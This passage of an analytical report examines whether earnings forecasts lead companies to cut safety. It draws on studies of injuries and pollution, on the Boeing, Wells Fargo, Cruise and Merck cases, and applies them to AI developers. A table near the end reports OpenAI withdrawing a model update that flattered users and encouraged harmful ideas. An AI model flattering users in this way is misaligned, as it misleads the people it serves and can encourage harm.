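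The two later studies have better comparison groups than Cheng and colleagues' study, and neither supports the claim that guidance generally leads companies to cut research. But all three studies concern quarterly earnings guidance, so they provide little evidence about annual revenue forecasts.

### Research budgets at companies that just meet analysts' forecasts

Terry's comparison of companies that just met and just missed analysts' forecasts covers research budgets as well as executives' pay. It uses about 11,000 yearly results from some 1,500 US companies between 1990 and 2018, and it tests analysts' forecasts, not guidance. After adjusting for each company's usual level and the effects of each year's economy, Terry found that research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met their forecasts than at those that just missed. Spending on sales and administration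 grew 3.5 points more slowly.

Investment in buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. Accounting rules can explain this, because a company subtracts research spending from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of a building over many years. Delaying a building therefore does little for this year's profit. Research spending equals about 60% of profit at a typical company in Terry's data, so spending 4.4% less on research would raise profit by about 2.6%. That is enough for a company to meet a forecast it would otherwise have narrowly missed.

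The companies that narrowly met their forecasts may also have lost useful research. Growth in their patenting was 23% lower over the following four years, which makes it less likely that they had only moved research costs to another line in their accounts.

Terry's caution about cause and effect applies here too. Companies choose whether to cut, and stronger companies can do so more easily, so they may be overrepresented among those that narrowly meet their forecasts. The pattern shows that some companies probably adjust their research spending to reach a forecast, but it doesn't show how much the average company would have spent without one.

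Aghamolla and colleagues have better evidence that pressure from the stock market causes such cuts. In 2003, US regulators began investigating several mutual fund companies for illegal trading. Investors withdrew their money, so the funds had to sell shares, and the price of those shares fell for reasons unrelated to the companies that had issued them. The study covers these companies from 2000 to 2006. Higher ownership by the accused funds, by a typical difference of one standard deviation, made a company 16.4 percentage points more likely to both cut research and meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Across the whole sample, companies did both in 11.2% of cases.

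This design reduces selection bias, because the fund scandal wasn't a response to the companies' own prospects. But it tests analysts' forecasts and a fall in the share price together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the forecasts, and it does not test guidance.

The researchers view the cuts favorably, in line with their theory that healthy companies cut investment to show their strength. Companies held heavily by the accused funds had better share returns when they met forecasts this way, around the earnings announcement and over the next three years. Companies that beat forecasts by a wide margin did not show the same tendency to cut research, which also fits the theory.

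Tong and Zhang (2023), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, found that investors usually react badly when managers cut research to meet a short-term earnings goal. The reaction was stronger at companies with more sophisticated investors and weaker at companies that had been spending too much on research. This is compatible with the results of Aghamolla and colleagues, who found favorable reactions only at companies that the scandal had hit hard. Tong and Zhang also found that pay based on earnings may cause managers to make such cuts, so managers may cut research for a larger bonus even if shareholders would prefer that they didn't.

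Investors have less reason to object to cuts in safety spending than to cuts in research. Shareholders bear most of the loss when a company cuts research, whereas much of the harm from safety cuts falls on workers, customers or the public.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) provides the closest large-sample evidence on safety. It matches companies' earnings to injury records from 2002 to 2011 from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the sample contains 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies, each covering one workplace, such as a factory or a distribution center. The study excludes financial companies, where physical injuries are rare, and regulated industries, where outside authorities already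 oversee operations.

In a study described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, researchers sorted companies into four groups by how their earnings compared with analysts' forecasts. Some beat the forecast by more than two cents a share, some met it or beat it by up to two cents, some just missed it and some missed it by a lot. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with 3.69 in the other three groups combined.

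After adjusting for other differences between companies, the researchers found a gap of 5% to 15%, depending on the method. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, puts it at roughly 12%. For a company with 10,000 workers and the lower of the two injury rates, a 12% increase would mean about 44 more injuries a year. OSHA's records cover relatively severe injuries, those that require professional medical treatment or time away from work.

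Caskey and Ozel couldn't observe pressure inside the companies, so they inferred it from how earnings compared with analysts' forecasts. More companies land just above forecasts than just below, and earlier research had found that those just above are more likely to have managed their earnings. Comparing them with other companies helps rule out simpler explanations for the extra injuries. If strong demand and busy factories were enough to cause the injuries, companies that beat forecasts comfortably should have had them too. If financial trouble were the cause, the injuries should have been concentrated at companies that missed forecasts.

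The researchers then looked for ways managers might have raised earnings, such as increasing workloads. At companies that met or just beat forecasts, a 10% increase in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries than the same increase at other companies. Employees who work faster may skip precautions, and those who work longer hours get less rest.

Injuries also rose at these companies when discretionary spending per employee fell below its expected level, which could mean less training, supervision or maintenance. This evidence is weaker because companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel had to use a broad category that also includes advertising and administration. Their data are consistent with cuts to safety budgets but don't show them directly.

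The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where injuries were more costly to the company or harder to ignore. Among companies that met or just beat forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states with high insurance premiums for workers' injuries. Rates were also lower at companies that depended more on government contracts, since governments often check bidders' safety records. This pattern supports the idea that managers weigh injuries against the forecast, because a general dislike of spending on safety would not obviously produce it.

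### Other explanations for the injuries

Caskey and Ozel mostly compared companies that found the last few cents needed to meet a forecast with companies that didn't need them, couldn't find them or chose not to. Their comparison groups could include a company that came under the same pressure but missed by a cent because it refused to overwork its staff. The 12% difference is therefore not the effect of having a forecast. If many companies resist the pressure, its average effect on injuries is smaller than 12%.

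Some companies also meet the forecast easily because they have persuaded analysts to lower it. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this is common among companies that often issue guidance. Including such companies in the comparison would make the difference in injuries look smaller than it is among companies that pushed their workers to meet the forecast.

Another possibility is that demanding managers both meet their targets and run dangerous workplaces, whatever analysts predict. Caskey and Ozel's controls may not fully capture management style. Reverse causation is less of a concern in its simplest form, where injuries themselves affect whether a company meets its forecasts. Injuries cost money, so they should push companies below their forecasts, which would hide the pattern rather than create it. But a company that had neglected safety for years might meet its forecasts because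 its costs were lower, without making any last-minute cuts.

A lack of cash could also make workplaces less safe. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found higher injury rates in Bureau of Labor Statistics data at companies with more debt or less cash flow. They argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to evaluate. Cash shortages and pressure to meet forecasts can both affect safety, and a company may face both in a bad quarter.

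Later research also links injuries to other sources of market pressure. UCLA Anderson Review reports that injury rates were 10% higher at companies that short sellers (investors who bet on a lower share price) had targeted. Injuries fell in the two years after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. This drop is consistent with market pressure causing injuries, but the new owners had another reason to improve safety, because they planned to sell the companies later and wanted to show buyers a clean safety record.

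None of these studies tests the effects of guidance. Caskey and Ozel's result would be evidence about guidance only if guidance made companies try harder to meet analysts' forecasts. Guidance might instead make the forecasts easier to meet.

### Pollution, and how closely regulators watch it

Pollution is a closer match to AI risk in that much of the harm falls on people outside the company. US companies released about 15% more toxic chemicals when they met or just beat analysts' forecasts, according to research that UCLA Anderson Review summarizes. The researchers found no such increase in sulfur dioxide. US regulators monitor sulfur dioxide in real time, while companies report the other chemicals themselves, months after the year ends. Managers may have cut back on pollution control where they were least likely to face a quick response.

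Companies with better environmental ratings polluted less overall, but increased their pollution more when they met forecasts. The researchers suggest that a good record gives a company leeway when it needs to raise earnings. A company with a reputation for responsibility therefore won't necessarily accept a missed forecast. An AI developer known for caution might similarly expect the public to forgive it for shortening one test.

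The research covers analysts' forecasts and has the same selection problem as the injury study. But pollution increased without an abnormal rise in production, so busier factories are unlikely to explain the increase.

UCLA Anderson Review also describes a study of Chinese companies in which state-owned enterprises under earnings pressure emitted more toxic gas. The Smith School of Business, where one of the researchers works, identifies the gas as sulfur dioxide. Monitoring may explain why the sulfur dioxide results differ between the two countries. In China, emissions rose only at companies controlled by the central government, which may shield them from local environmental inspectors.

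### More analysts, fewer injuries

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies covered by more analysts had lower injury rates, the opposite of what we might expect if analysts' forecasts made workplaces more dangerous. They used OSHA data for the same decade, with 31,336 yearly records from 1,856 companies. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage went with an injury rate 16.4% below the average.

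Safer companies might simply attract more analysts, so Bradley and colleagues looked at companies that lost analysts because brokerage firms closed or merged, which had nothing to do with the companies' workplace safety. Injury rates afterward were 33.2% higher than at similar workplaces whose companies hadn't lost analysts. This is a large effect for a small change in coverage, so there is reason for some caution about its exact size, but its direction matches the main result.

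Companies covered by more analysts invested more in safety, were more likely to tie their chief executive's pay to it, and discussed it more often on earnings calls. Even analysts who don't care about workers have a reason to watch safety, because injuries can lead to lawsuits, fines and lost production. *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Jing, Keasey and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that companies released more toxic pollution after losing analysts, partly because they faced fewer environmental questions on earnings calls and invested less in pollution control.

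These studies are more compatible with Caskey and Ozel than they seem. Bradley and colleagues measured how many analysts follow a company, not whether the company strained to meet their forecasts. They found fewer injuries at companies with more analysts, even after controlling for attempts to meet forecasts. The same analyst can press a company to raise its quarterly earnings and later question it about an explosion.

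Whether AI companies cut safety spending to meet forecasts depends largely on what analysts ask about. Analysts who follow a drilling company know that a fatal accident will cost it money. Those who follow an AI developer may pay less attention to unfinished model tests if they think the developer is unlikely to lose money over them, or if the harm would mostly fall on others.

### How closely do these cases resemble withholding an AI model?

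The cuts examined in the injury and pollution studies most resemble small cuts to an AI developer's safety work, such as testing for three weeks instead of six or moving testers to a product launch. Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation for workplace safety cuts also applies to testing, because its benefits arrive later and are hard to measure.

The sums can also be similar. Tamarack, the invented developer worth $1 trillion, has 10 billion shares at $100 each. A week's delay costs it $120 million in profit, or 1.2 cents a share before tax, which is within the two-cent range where Caskey and Ozel looked for signs of pressure. Holding the model back from May 18 to the end of June costs $750 million, or 7.5 cents a share, which is more than managers could usually recover with minor cuts elsewhere. The injury evidence therefore supports concern about pressure to avoid short delays more than long ones.

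In one respect, the injury studies probably overstate the risk that financial targets pose to the most serious AI decisions, such as whether to withhold a finished model. Injuries result from thousands of choices by supervisors and workers, and Caskey and Ozel think people often lose sight of safety while they chase a target. A board that has just read a report about biological weapons is less likely to overlook the danger, though it may still knowingly decide to release the model.

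The studies of research spending are an even poorer guide to a halt in training. Cutting research spending raises a company's current profit, which is why managers under pressure do it. Stopping work on a future model could also raise current profit if the developer can stop paying for the computers. In that case, a quarterly profit forecast might encourage the halt.

Most of the large studies also measure earnings per share, so their evidence on spending cuts would apply more directly to Amazon, which forecasts operating income, than to a developer that forecasts only revenue.

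The protections that weakened the link between forecasts and workplace injuries are only partly available in AI. Employers pay more for insurance after workers get hurt, but Anthropic has told investors that insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Government customers could check a developer's safety record before they buy, but their influence depends on what they want. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions.

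Researchers also cannot easily repeat these studies for AI. Workplace injuries are common enough that a 12% difference shows up in the records of 868 companies. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and the worst accidents are rare or have never happened. A developer could skip tests before every launch for years without leaving a pattern in accident records, so researchers will have to examine individual decisions.

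## What happened at Boeing, Wells Fargo, Cruise and Merck?

Studies of many companies rarely show why managers made a particular choice, but official investigations sometimes do. Wells Fargo's records provide the most direct evidence linking a published figure to misconduct, although nobody's safety was at stake. At Boeing, managers refused to stop a production line partly because of the share price, but the flaw that caused two crashes had other origins. The evidence about targets at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is weaker. Merck withdrew a profitable drug and cut its profit forecast four years after the first clear warning.

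### Boeing's factory in 2018

In January 2018, Boeing (2018) told investors to expect 810 to 815 airliner deliveries that year and about $15 billion of operating cash flow, the cash its regular business generates. Gates, a *Seattle Times* reporter, later described cash flow as the main number the stock market used to judge Boeing. Airlines pay much of a plane's price on delivery, so a late delivery delays that payment.

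Both forecasts depended on the 737 MAX, which Boeing built in Renton, Washington. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, uses Boeing's calls with analysts to trace the factory's production goals. Boeing had raised output from 42 planes a month to 47 in 2017, and it planned to reach 52 in 2018 and 57 in 2019. On the January call, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said he was confident of meeting the 2018 goal.

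By June, suppliers had fallen behind and 38 unfinished planes stood outside the factory. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, to warn that employees were exhausted and that some were bypassing established procedures to keep to the schedule. Pierson recommended shutting down the line temporarily so that they could catch up.

Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but he and Pierson did not meet until July. Pierson later testified that he told Campbell the armed forces would stop work in such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." A week after the meeting, Muilenburg told analysts that production was still increasing.

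The factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule by early September. According to a *Seattle Times* article that the House Transportation Committee quotes, some work groups asked whether the lines could stop. Managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's stock price. This is the clearest sign in the Boeing records that concern about investors helped block a pause. However, the stock price was one of three reasons, and the account comes from a newspaper rather than from minutes or emails.

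A one-month halt at the peak production rate would have initially cost Boeing $624 million to $780 million. This figure is based on an estimate by the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited by the committee, that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. Boeing would have received most of the money later, since it had thousands of orders waiting. But the halt would also have cut that year's deliveries by about 50 planes, when the forecast range for deliveries spanned only five.

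Boeing still missed its delivery forecast, delivering 806 planes, four fewer than the bottom of its range. But its cash flow of $15.3 billion slightly beat its forecast, and Gates reported that the results were well above Wall Street's expectations. Investors therefore seem to have cared little about the narrow miss on deliveries, at least in a year of record profit.

### What caused the 737 MAX crashes

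A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had let MCAS act on data from a single sensor and had not told pilots that the software existed.

Boeing built both planes shortly after Pierson's warnings, but the committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash. Boeing had made the key design decisions years earlier, so stopping the line would not have fixed MCAS. The Renton records do show how managers responded to a request to pause.

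Money influenced the design too. Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to let airlines move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. Engineers proposed a backup system for estimating airspeed, which could have helped the Lion Air pilots recognize the failed sensor. According to an internal complaint reported in the press, managers rejected the system three times because of its cost and the extra training it might require.

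The program's general manager also had countdown clocks installed in a conference room to show the time left until milestones such as the first flight. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Competition with Airbus explains these choices at least as well as financial guidance does. Even a privately owned Boeing would have wanted a cheaper plane that required less training. The committee also blamed engineers' faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and weak FAA oversight. A forecast of annual deliveries could have added to the pressure, but the designers were working on a plane that would not enter service until 2017.

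### A forecast issued between the crashes

Boeing's guidance for 2019 is more relevant to a safety pause. According to the SEC (2022), an internal review after the Lion Air crash concluded that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue". Boeing began redesigning the software but did not ask airlines to stop flying the planes. On January 30, 2019, Boeing (2019) forecast 895 to 905 deliveries for the year, about 100 more than in 2018, and operating cash flow of $17.0 billion to $17.5 billion.

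Unlike the invented developer Larkspur, Boeing discovered a danger before it published its forecast, so the forecast cannot explain why it had kept the MAX in service until then. Boeing could have published a wider range or said that the forecast assumed no interruption to MAX deliveries. The release's long list of risks mentioned "stringent performance and reliability standards" but not the MCAS review.

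The forecast may have made it harder to ground the planes in February, but no public record shows executives weighing it against a grounding. General pressure to reward shareholders is easier to document. Boeing spent $12.9 billion on dividends and share buybacks in 2018, or 95% of its free cash flow. That December, less than two months after the Lion Air crash, the board raised the dividend by 20% and authorized another $20 billion of buybacks.

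Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. Boeing slowed production to 42 planes a month in April 2019 and stopped it in January 2020, about 18 months after Pierson had recommended a halt. By then it was storing about 400 finished planes that it could not deliver. The committee concluded that Boeing stopped because of these undelivered planes, not because of the problems Pierson had described.

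The grounding cost Boeing far more than it had allowed for in its forecast. Boeing (2020) reported 2019 revenue of $76.6 billion, almost $33 billion below the bottom of its forecast range. Operations used $2.4 billion of cash, whereas Boeing had forecast that they would generate at least $17 billion.

The SEC charged Boeing and Muilenburg with misleading investors about safety, not with missing the forecast. A month after the first crash, Boeing assured the public that the MAX was as safe as any plane ever flown, without disclosing the internal review. After the second, Muilenburg told analysts that nothing had slipped through the certification process, although he knew of information that called this into question. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Boeing's penalty was about 1% of the gap between its forecast and actual cash flow.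 Later litigation over the directors' liability concerned how the board oversaw safety.

### New targets, and the door plug

In November 2022, Boeing's finance chief, Brian West, told investors that free cash flow was "our primary financial metric" and projected about $10 billion of it a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Boeing's *Investor Day* (2022). The company's recovery plan assumed that it would build 50 MAX planes a month, up from 31 at the time, as FOX 13 Seattle's *Problem-plagued Boeing sets ambitious turnaround targets* (2022) reported.

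Boeing's forecast for 2023 allowed for some problems. West said the company would deliver between 400 and 450 of its 737s but was aiming for at least 425. He said deliveries would total 400 if they stayed in the low 30s each month all year, which he did not expect. A slow first half would also give the factory and its suppliers time to stabilize.

Boeing needed more room than its original delivery range allowed. In October 2023, after a supplier had drilled faulty holes in part of the fuselage, Boeing cut the range to 375 to 400 planes. It kept its cash flow forecast and ended the year within it. The company accepted the lower public delivery target so that it could inspect and repair its planes.

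On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Workers had opened the panel at Boeing's Renton factory the previous September to repair damaged rivets, and Boeing had no record of the work.

The factory workers' accounts suggest several causes. The Seattle Times reported that workers interviewed by NTSB investigators described persistent problems on the factory floor. The newspaper's own interviews with a dozen current and former employees pointed to the loss of experienced mechanics, thousands of new hires who were struggling to learn the job, and a shortage of tools. Production goals could have made each of these problems more dangerous. But a factory with inexperienced staff and poor records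 could also lose track of four bolts at a lower production rate, and no public evidence connects this repair to the cash flow target.

Later that month, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month, and it did not raise the limit to 42 until October 2025. Boeing also declined to give a financial forecast for 2024. Its chief executive, David Calhoun, said that it was not the time for targets and that the company would concentrate on each next airplane. By August, Boeing's shares had fallen more than 33% since the start of the year, according to Fortune (2024), which attributed the fall to the company's troubles as a whole.

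| Boeing's forecast | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, 2018 | 810–815 | 806 |
| Operating cash flow, 2018 | About $15.0 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Deliveries, 2019 | 895–905 | 380 |
| Operating cash flow, 2019 | $17.0–17.5 billion | –$2.4 billion |
| 737 deliveries, 2023 | 400–450, later 375–400 | 396 |
| Free cash flow, 2023 | $3–5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Free cash flow, 2025 or 2026 | About $10 billion a year | Postponed in 2024, when Boeing used up about $14 billion |

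Calhoun's decision to stop giving guidance suggests that Boeing's leaders thought a published target could interfere with fixing the factory. It also suggests that a company can stop when it needs to, although Boeing did so only after an accident had damaged its credibility with investors.

### Wells Fargo's count of products per customer

Wells Fargo regularly told investors how many of its products the average retail household used. It presented this "cross-sell metric" as proof that customers valued the bank and returned to buy more. The figure was about six in the mid-2010s, and the bank's internal goal was eight. Investors used the metric to judge the bank's growth prospects, although it was not guidance because it described existing business.

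Wells Fargo said it sold customers only what they needed. But the SEC alleged in its complaint against Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, that the bank pushed employees to sell large volumes of products with little regard for whether customers would use them. Employees opened millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and sold customers others they did not want. The bank counted unused accounts in its published metric, sometimes for years.

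A 2017 report by Wells Fargo's independent directors found that branch employees faced aggressive sales goals and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Regional leaders called the annual sales plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. When these leaders objected, senior managers in the retail bank generally kept the goals high.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo & Company*, the bank failed to tell investors that its sales model had caused widespread illegal and unethical conduct. The SEC (2020) fined the bank $500 million for misleading investors, as part of a $3 billion settlement that also involved the Department of Justice. The chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed to pay the SEC $2.5 million.

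Tolstedt's penalties were larger. She agreed to pay the SEC $3 million, and a bank regulator had already fined her $17 million and banned her from the industry, according to Banking Dive. Neither she nor the bank went on trial over the metric, but Tolstedt agreed to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. A judge later sentenced her to probation.

Sales quotas could have led to cheating at Wells Fargo even if the bank had never published the metric. Many banks set quotas because extra accounts usually bring in fees and deposits, and employees who fear dismissal may cheat whether or not investors see the totals. Wells Fargo's managers also ran its branches with unusual independence, which made it easier for Tolstedt's division to hide the problem from the board.

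An early review of about two million suspect Wells Fargo accounts found only a few million dollars in fees, so the desire for fees does not explain why the bank kept counting accounts that nobody used. Each of these accounts raised the number that investors saw, and removing them would have meant publishing a lower figure and explaining why. The published metric therefore gave senior managers a reason to tolerate bad accounts that no longer served any commercial purpose.

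At Wells Fargo, a published metric corrupted the company's conduct. Customers lost money and time, and sometimes had their credit ratings damaged, but this was not a safety failure, because nobody had to decide whether a product was too dangerous to sell. Something similar could happen with figures that AI developers define for themselves, such as run-rate revenue or numbers of users. A developer that has built its reputation on such a number may be slow to remove accounts that it should close, including those of people who misuse its models.

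Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals in October 2016. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, a limit that lasted until June 2025. As with Boeing, a regulator responded to misconduct under a growth target by restricting growth.

### Cruise and the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise is the case closest to AI companies because its product was an AI system. The company, owned mostly by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and a few other cities. In October 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030. In September 2022, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said it was on course for $1 billion in 2025.

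Both figures required rapid expansion from a small base. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. A week later, one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet during the DMV's investigation. Cruise agreed, but kept preparing to enter other cities.

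On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met several regulators the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew what had happened, according to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024.

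The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service across the country. The pause was technically easy, and an AI developer could withdraw a model from sale about as quickly.

Vogt resigned in November, and Cruise later dismissed nine other leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for its incomplete reports. It also admitted in an agreement with prosecutors to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

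The evidence that revenue targets caused this conduct is thin. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that company insiders blamed a culture, led by Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. But the insiders described a race to dominate the market before competitors such as Waymo. Even without GM's forecasts, a start-up in such a race would have wanted to expand quickly.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the failure to poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, not to the targets. It found that executives were preoccupied with correcting news reports that a Cruise car had caused the original collision, but it did not establish that they had intended to deceive regulators.

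That finding is limited evidence about the role of targets, because Cruise paid for the investigation and asked the lawyers mainly about its response to the crash. They had less reason to examine whether GM's revenue plans had put too many cars on the road too early. Cruise also described its conduct more harshly in its later admission to prosecutors than the law firm had.

Cruise had a simpler motive to say little. It needed to keep its permits to operate in its most important market, regardless of what GM had told investors. The targets may have made the permits more valuable to the company, since it could hardly earn $1 billion in 2025 from a suspended service, but no published document shows an executive making that connection.

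GM had little to lose if Cruise missed its 2025 target of $1 billion in revenue, which was less than 1% of GM's 2023 revenue of more than $170 billion. Cruise was losing more than $2 billion a year. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and the growing competition. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

A revenue forecast for a distant year therefore did not stop GM from ending the project once its costs and delays had grown. Ending it also raised GM's near-term profit. A developer that gets all its revenue from AI could not give up its product as easily.

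### Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx

Merck is the only one of these companies that withdrew a major product before a regulator forced it to. The product was Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis and other conditions, which brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, roughly 11% of Merck's sales. In September 2004, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent colon growths found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. The difference became clear after patients had taken the drug for 18 months.

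Merck announced the withdrawal on September 30, about a week after its executives learned of the result. It said that lost sales, returned pills and other costs would reduce its 2004 profit by 50 to 60 cents a share, from a forecast of a little over $3. Merck acknowledged at the time that it could have tried to keep the drug on sale with stronger warnings.

Merck's shares fell 27% that day, reducing the company's market value by about $27 billion. The reduction of 55 cents a share in that year's profit came to about $1.2 billion, less than a twentieth of the loss in market value. Merck was also losing many years of Vioxx sales, and investors expected lawsuits. The missed forecast probably explains very little of the fall, because any announcement of the drug's danger would have caused most of it.

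In the terms used for Tamarack, the invented developer, L (the cost of stopping) was very large in Merck's case, but we can learn little from it about K (the extra penalty for missing a forecast). Merck had published a profit forecast, but neither L nor K prevented it from making one of the most expensive withdrawals in its industry's history.

But Merck had received a warning in March 2000. In a trial of about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, those who took Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those who took an older painkiller, naproxen. The published paper reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The *New England Journal of Medicine* later criticized the paper for omitting three more. The authors said those three had occurred after a cutoff date.

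Merck argued that Vioxx only looked dangerous in the trial because the comparison drug, naproxen, protected the heart. In private, Merck's head of research wrote that the heart problems were clearly there and probably came from how the drug worked. In September 2001, the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told Merck to stop playing down the risk in its promotion. Merck added the trial's results to the label in April 2002.

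The best non-financial explanation for the delay is scientific uncertainty. The 2000 trial had no placebo group, and naproxen has some effect on blood clotting. A long review commissioned by Merck's board concluded in 2006 that executives had acted in good faith. But in 2000 or 2001 Merck could have started a large trial designed to measure heart risk, and it had a strong commercial reason not to. Vioxx was competing closely with a similar drug, Celebrex, and several of Merck's older products were losing their patents.

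These facts suggest pressure to protect sales, but they do not show that a particular profit forecast caused the delay. The delay lasted four years, much longer than the quarter or year that guidance usually covers. Managers who only wanted to avoid missing one forecast could have lowered the next one.

Waiting cost Merck about $6.6 billion before lawyers' fees: $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' lawsuits, $950 million to resolve a federal case over its marketing, and $830 million to settle with shareholders. But Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in revenue each year in the meantime, so shareholders may not have lost much by the delay. Patients bore most of the harm. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

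AI developers are likely to face evidence more like Merck's in 2000 than in 2004. A test may suggest that a model is dangerous without ruling out an innocent explanation, and a company with sales to protect can find reasons to wait for better data. Financial pressure then affects which experiments the company runs, long before anyone proposes a withdrawal. Investors may react differently to a withheld AI model than they did to the withdrawal of Vioxx, because a delayed model may still go on sale.

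### How directly the records implicate the targets

The grades below rate the evidence that a public figure affected a decision. They do not rate how badly the company behaved.

| Decision | Closest documented link to a public figure | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo kept counting unused accounts | The accounts raised the metric that the bank published | Strong, but no safety decision |
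| Boeing kept the Renton line running in 2018 | Managers reportedly cited the stock price, and Boeing repeated its production goals to analysts | Moderate |
| Boeing let MCAS rely on one sensor | Cost and schedule pressure, mostly from competition with Airbus | Weak |
| Boeing kept the MAX in service after the first crash | It issued higher guidance while redesigning the software | Weak, because the danger was known first |
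| Boeing delivered a plane without four bolts | The factory was trying to raise output | Weak |
| Cruise did not tell regulators about the dragging | The company needed its permits to reach its revenue goals | Weak |
| Merck kept selling Vioxx from 2000 to 2004 | The drug provided a large share of sales | Weak |
| Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 | It cut its profit forecast in order to stop | The forecast did not prevent the decision |

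None of these records shows that managers would have decided differently without the published figure. The Renton case comes closest among the safety decisions, but suppliers and airlines also gave Boeing reasons to keep building, and it had promised planes to customers as well as cash to investors.

These cases also cannot show how often targets do harm, because their outcomes made them famous. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies publish ambitious targets, and that 1% of companies suffer a disaster each year, with or without a target. On average, nine of the ten disasters each year would happen at companies with targets. Someone who studied only the disasters would therefore find a public target in almost every case, even though the targets had no effect.

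Investigations add another bias. After a disaster, lawyers and congressional staff read hundreds of thousands of pages looking for signs of commercial pressure, which they could probably find at most large companies. Nobody searches the files of a company that missed its forecast to fix a product and then had no accident. Boeing lowered its delivery range for such a fix in October 2023, and that decision would have attracted little notice if the door plug had not blown off three months later.

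A fairer study would start with safety problems that companies discovered shortly before the end of a reporting period. It would then compare how companies responded when a pause would have made them miss a forecast with how they responded when it would not have. The large-sample studies of injuries and pollution are closer to this than any collection of scandals.

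## Do investors punish AI companies for caution?

Investors have seldom visibly punished an AI company for holding back a product. But most cautious decisions since 2025 put little revenue at risk, and Anthropic made the largest ones before its shares were publicly traded. AI companies have also rushed releases, and people who described the rush mostly blamed competition.

### Cautious decisions since 2025

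The table covers decisions to withhold, delay or withdraw a product, or to refuse a customer, because of concerns about safety or misuse. For comparison, it also includes the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, which the US government ordered.

| Decision | Stated reason | Revenue at stake | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, April 2025 | It flattered users and encouraged harmful ideas | Little, since an older version replaced it | No clear financial effect |
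| OpenAI delayed a free, downloadable model, July 2025 | More safety tests | Little | Release in August |
| Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | National security | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion by February |
| Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Mass surveillance of civilians | Undisclosed | No clear financial effect |
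| Google took its Gemma model off one platform, November 2025 | False claims about a US senator | Little | No clear financial effect |
| Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters, January 2026 | Parental controls were unfinished | Undisclosed | No clear financial effect |
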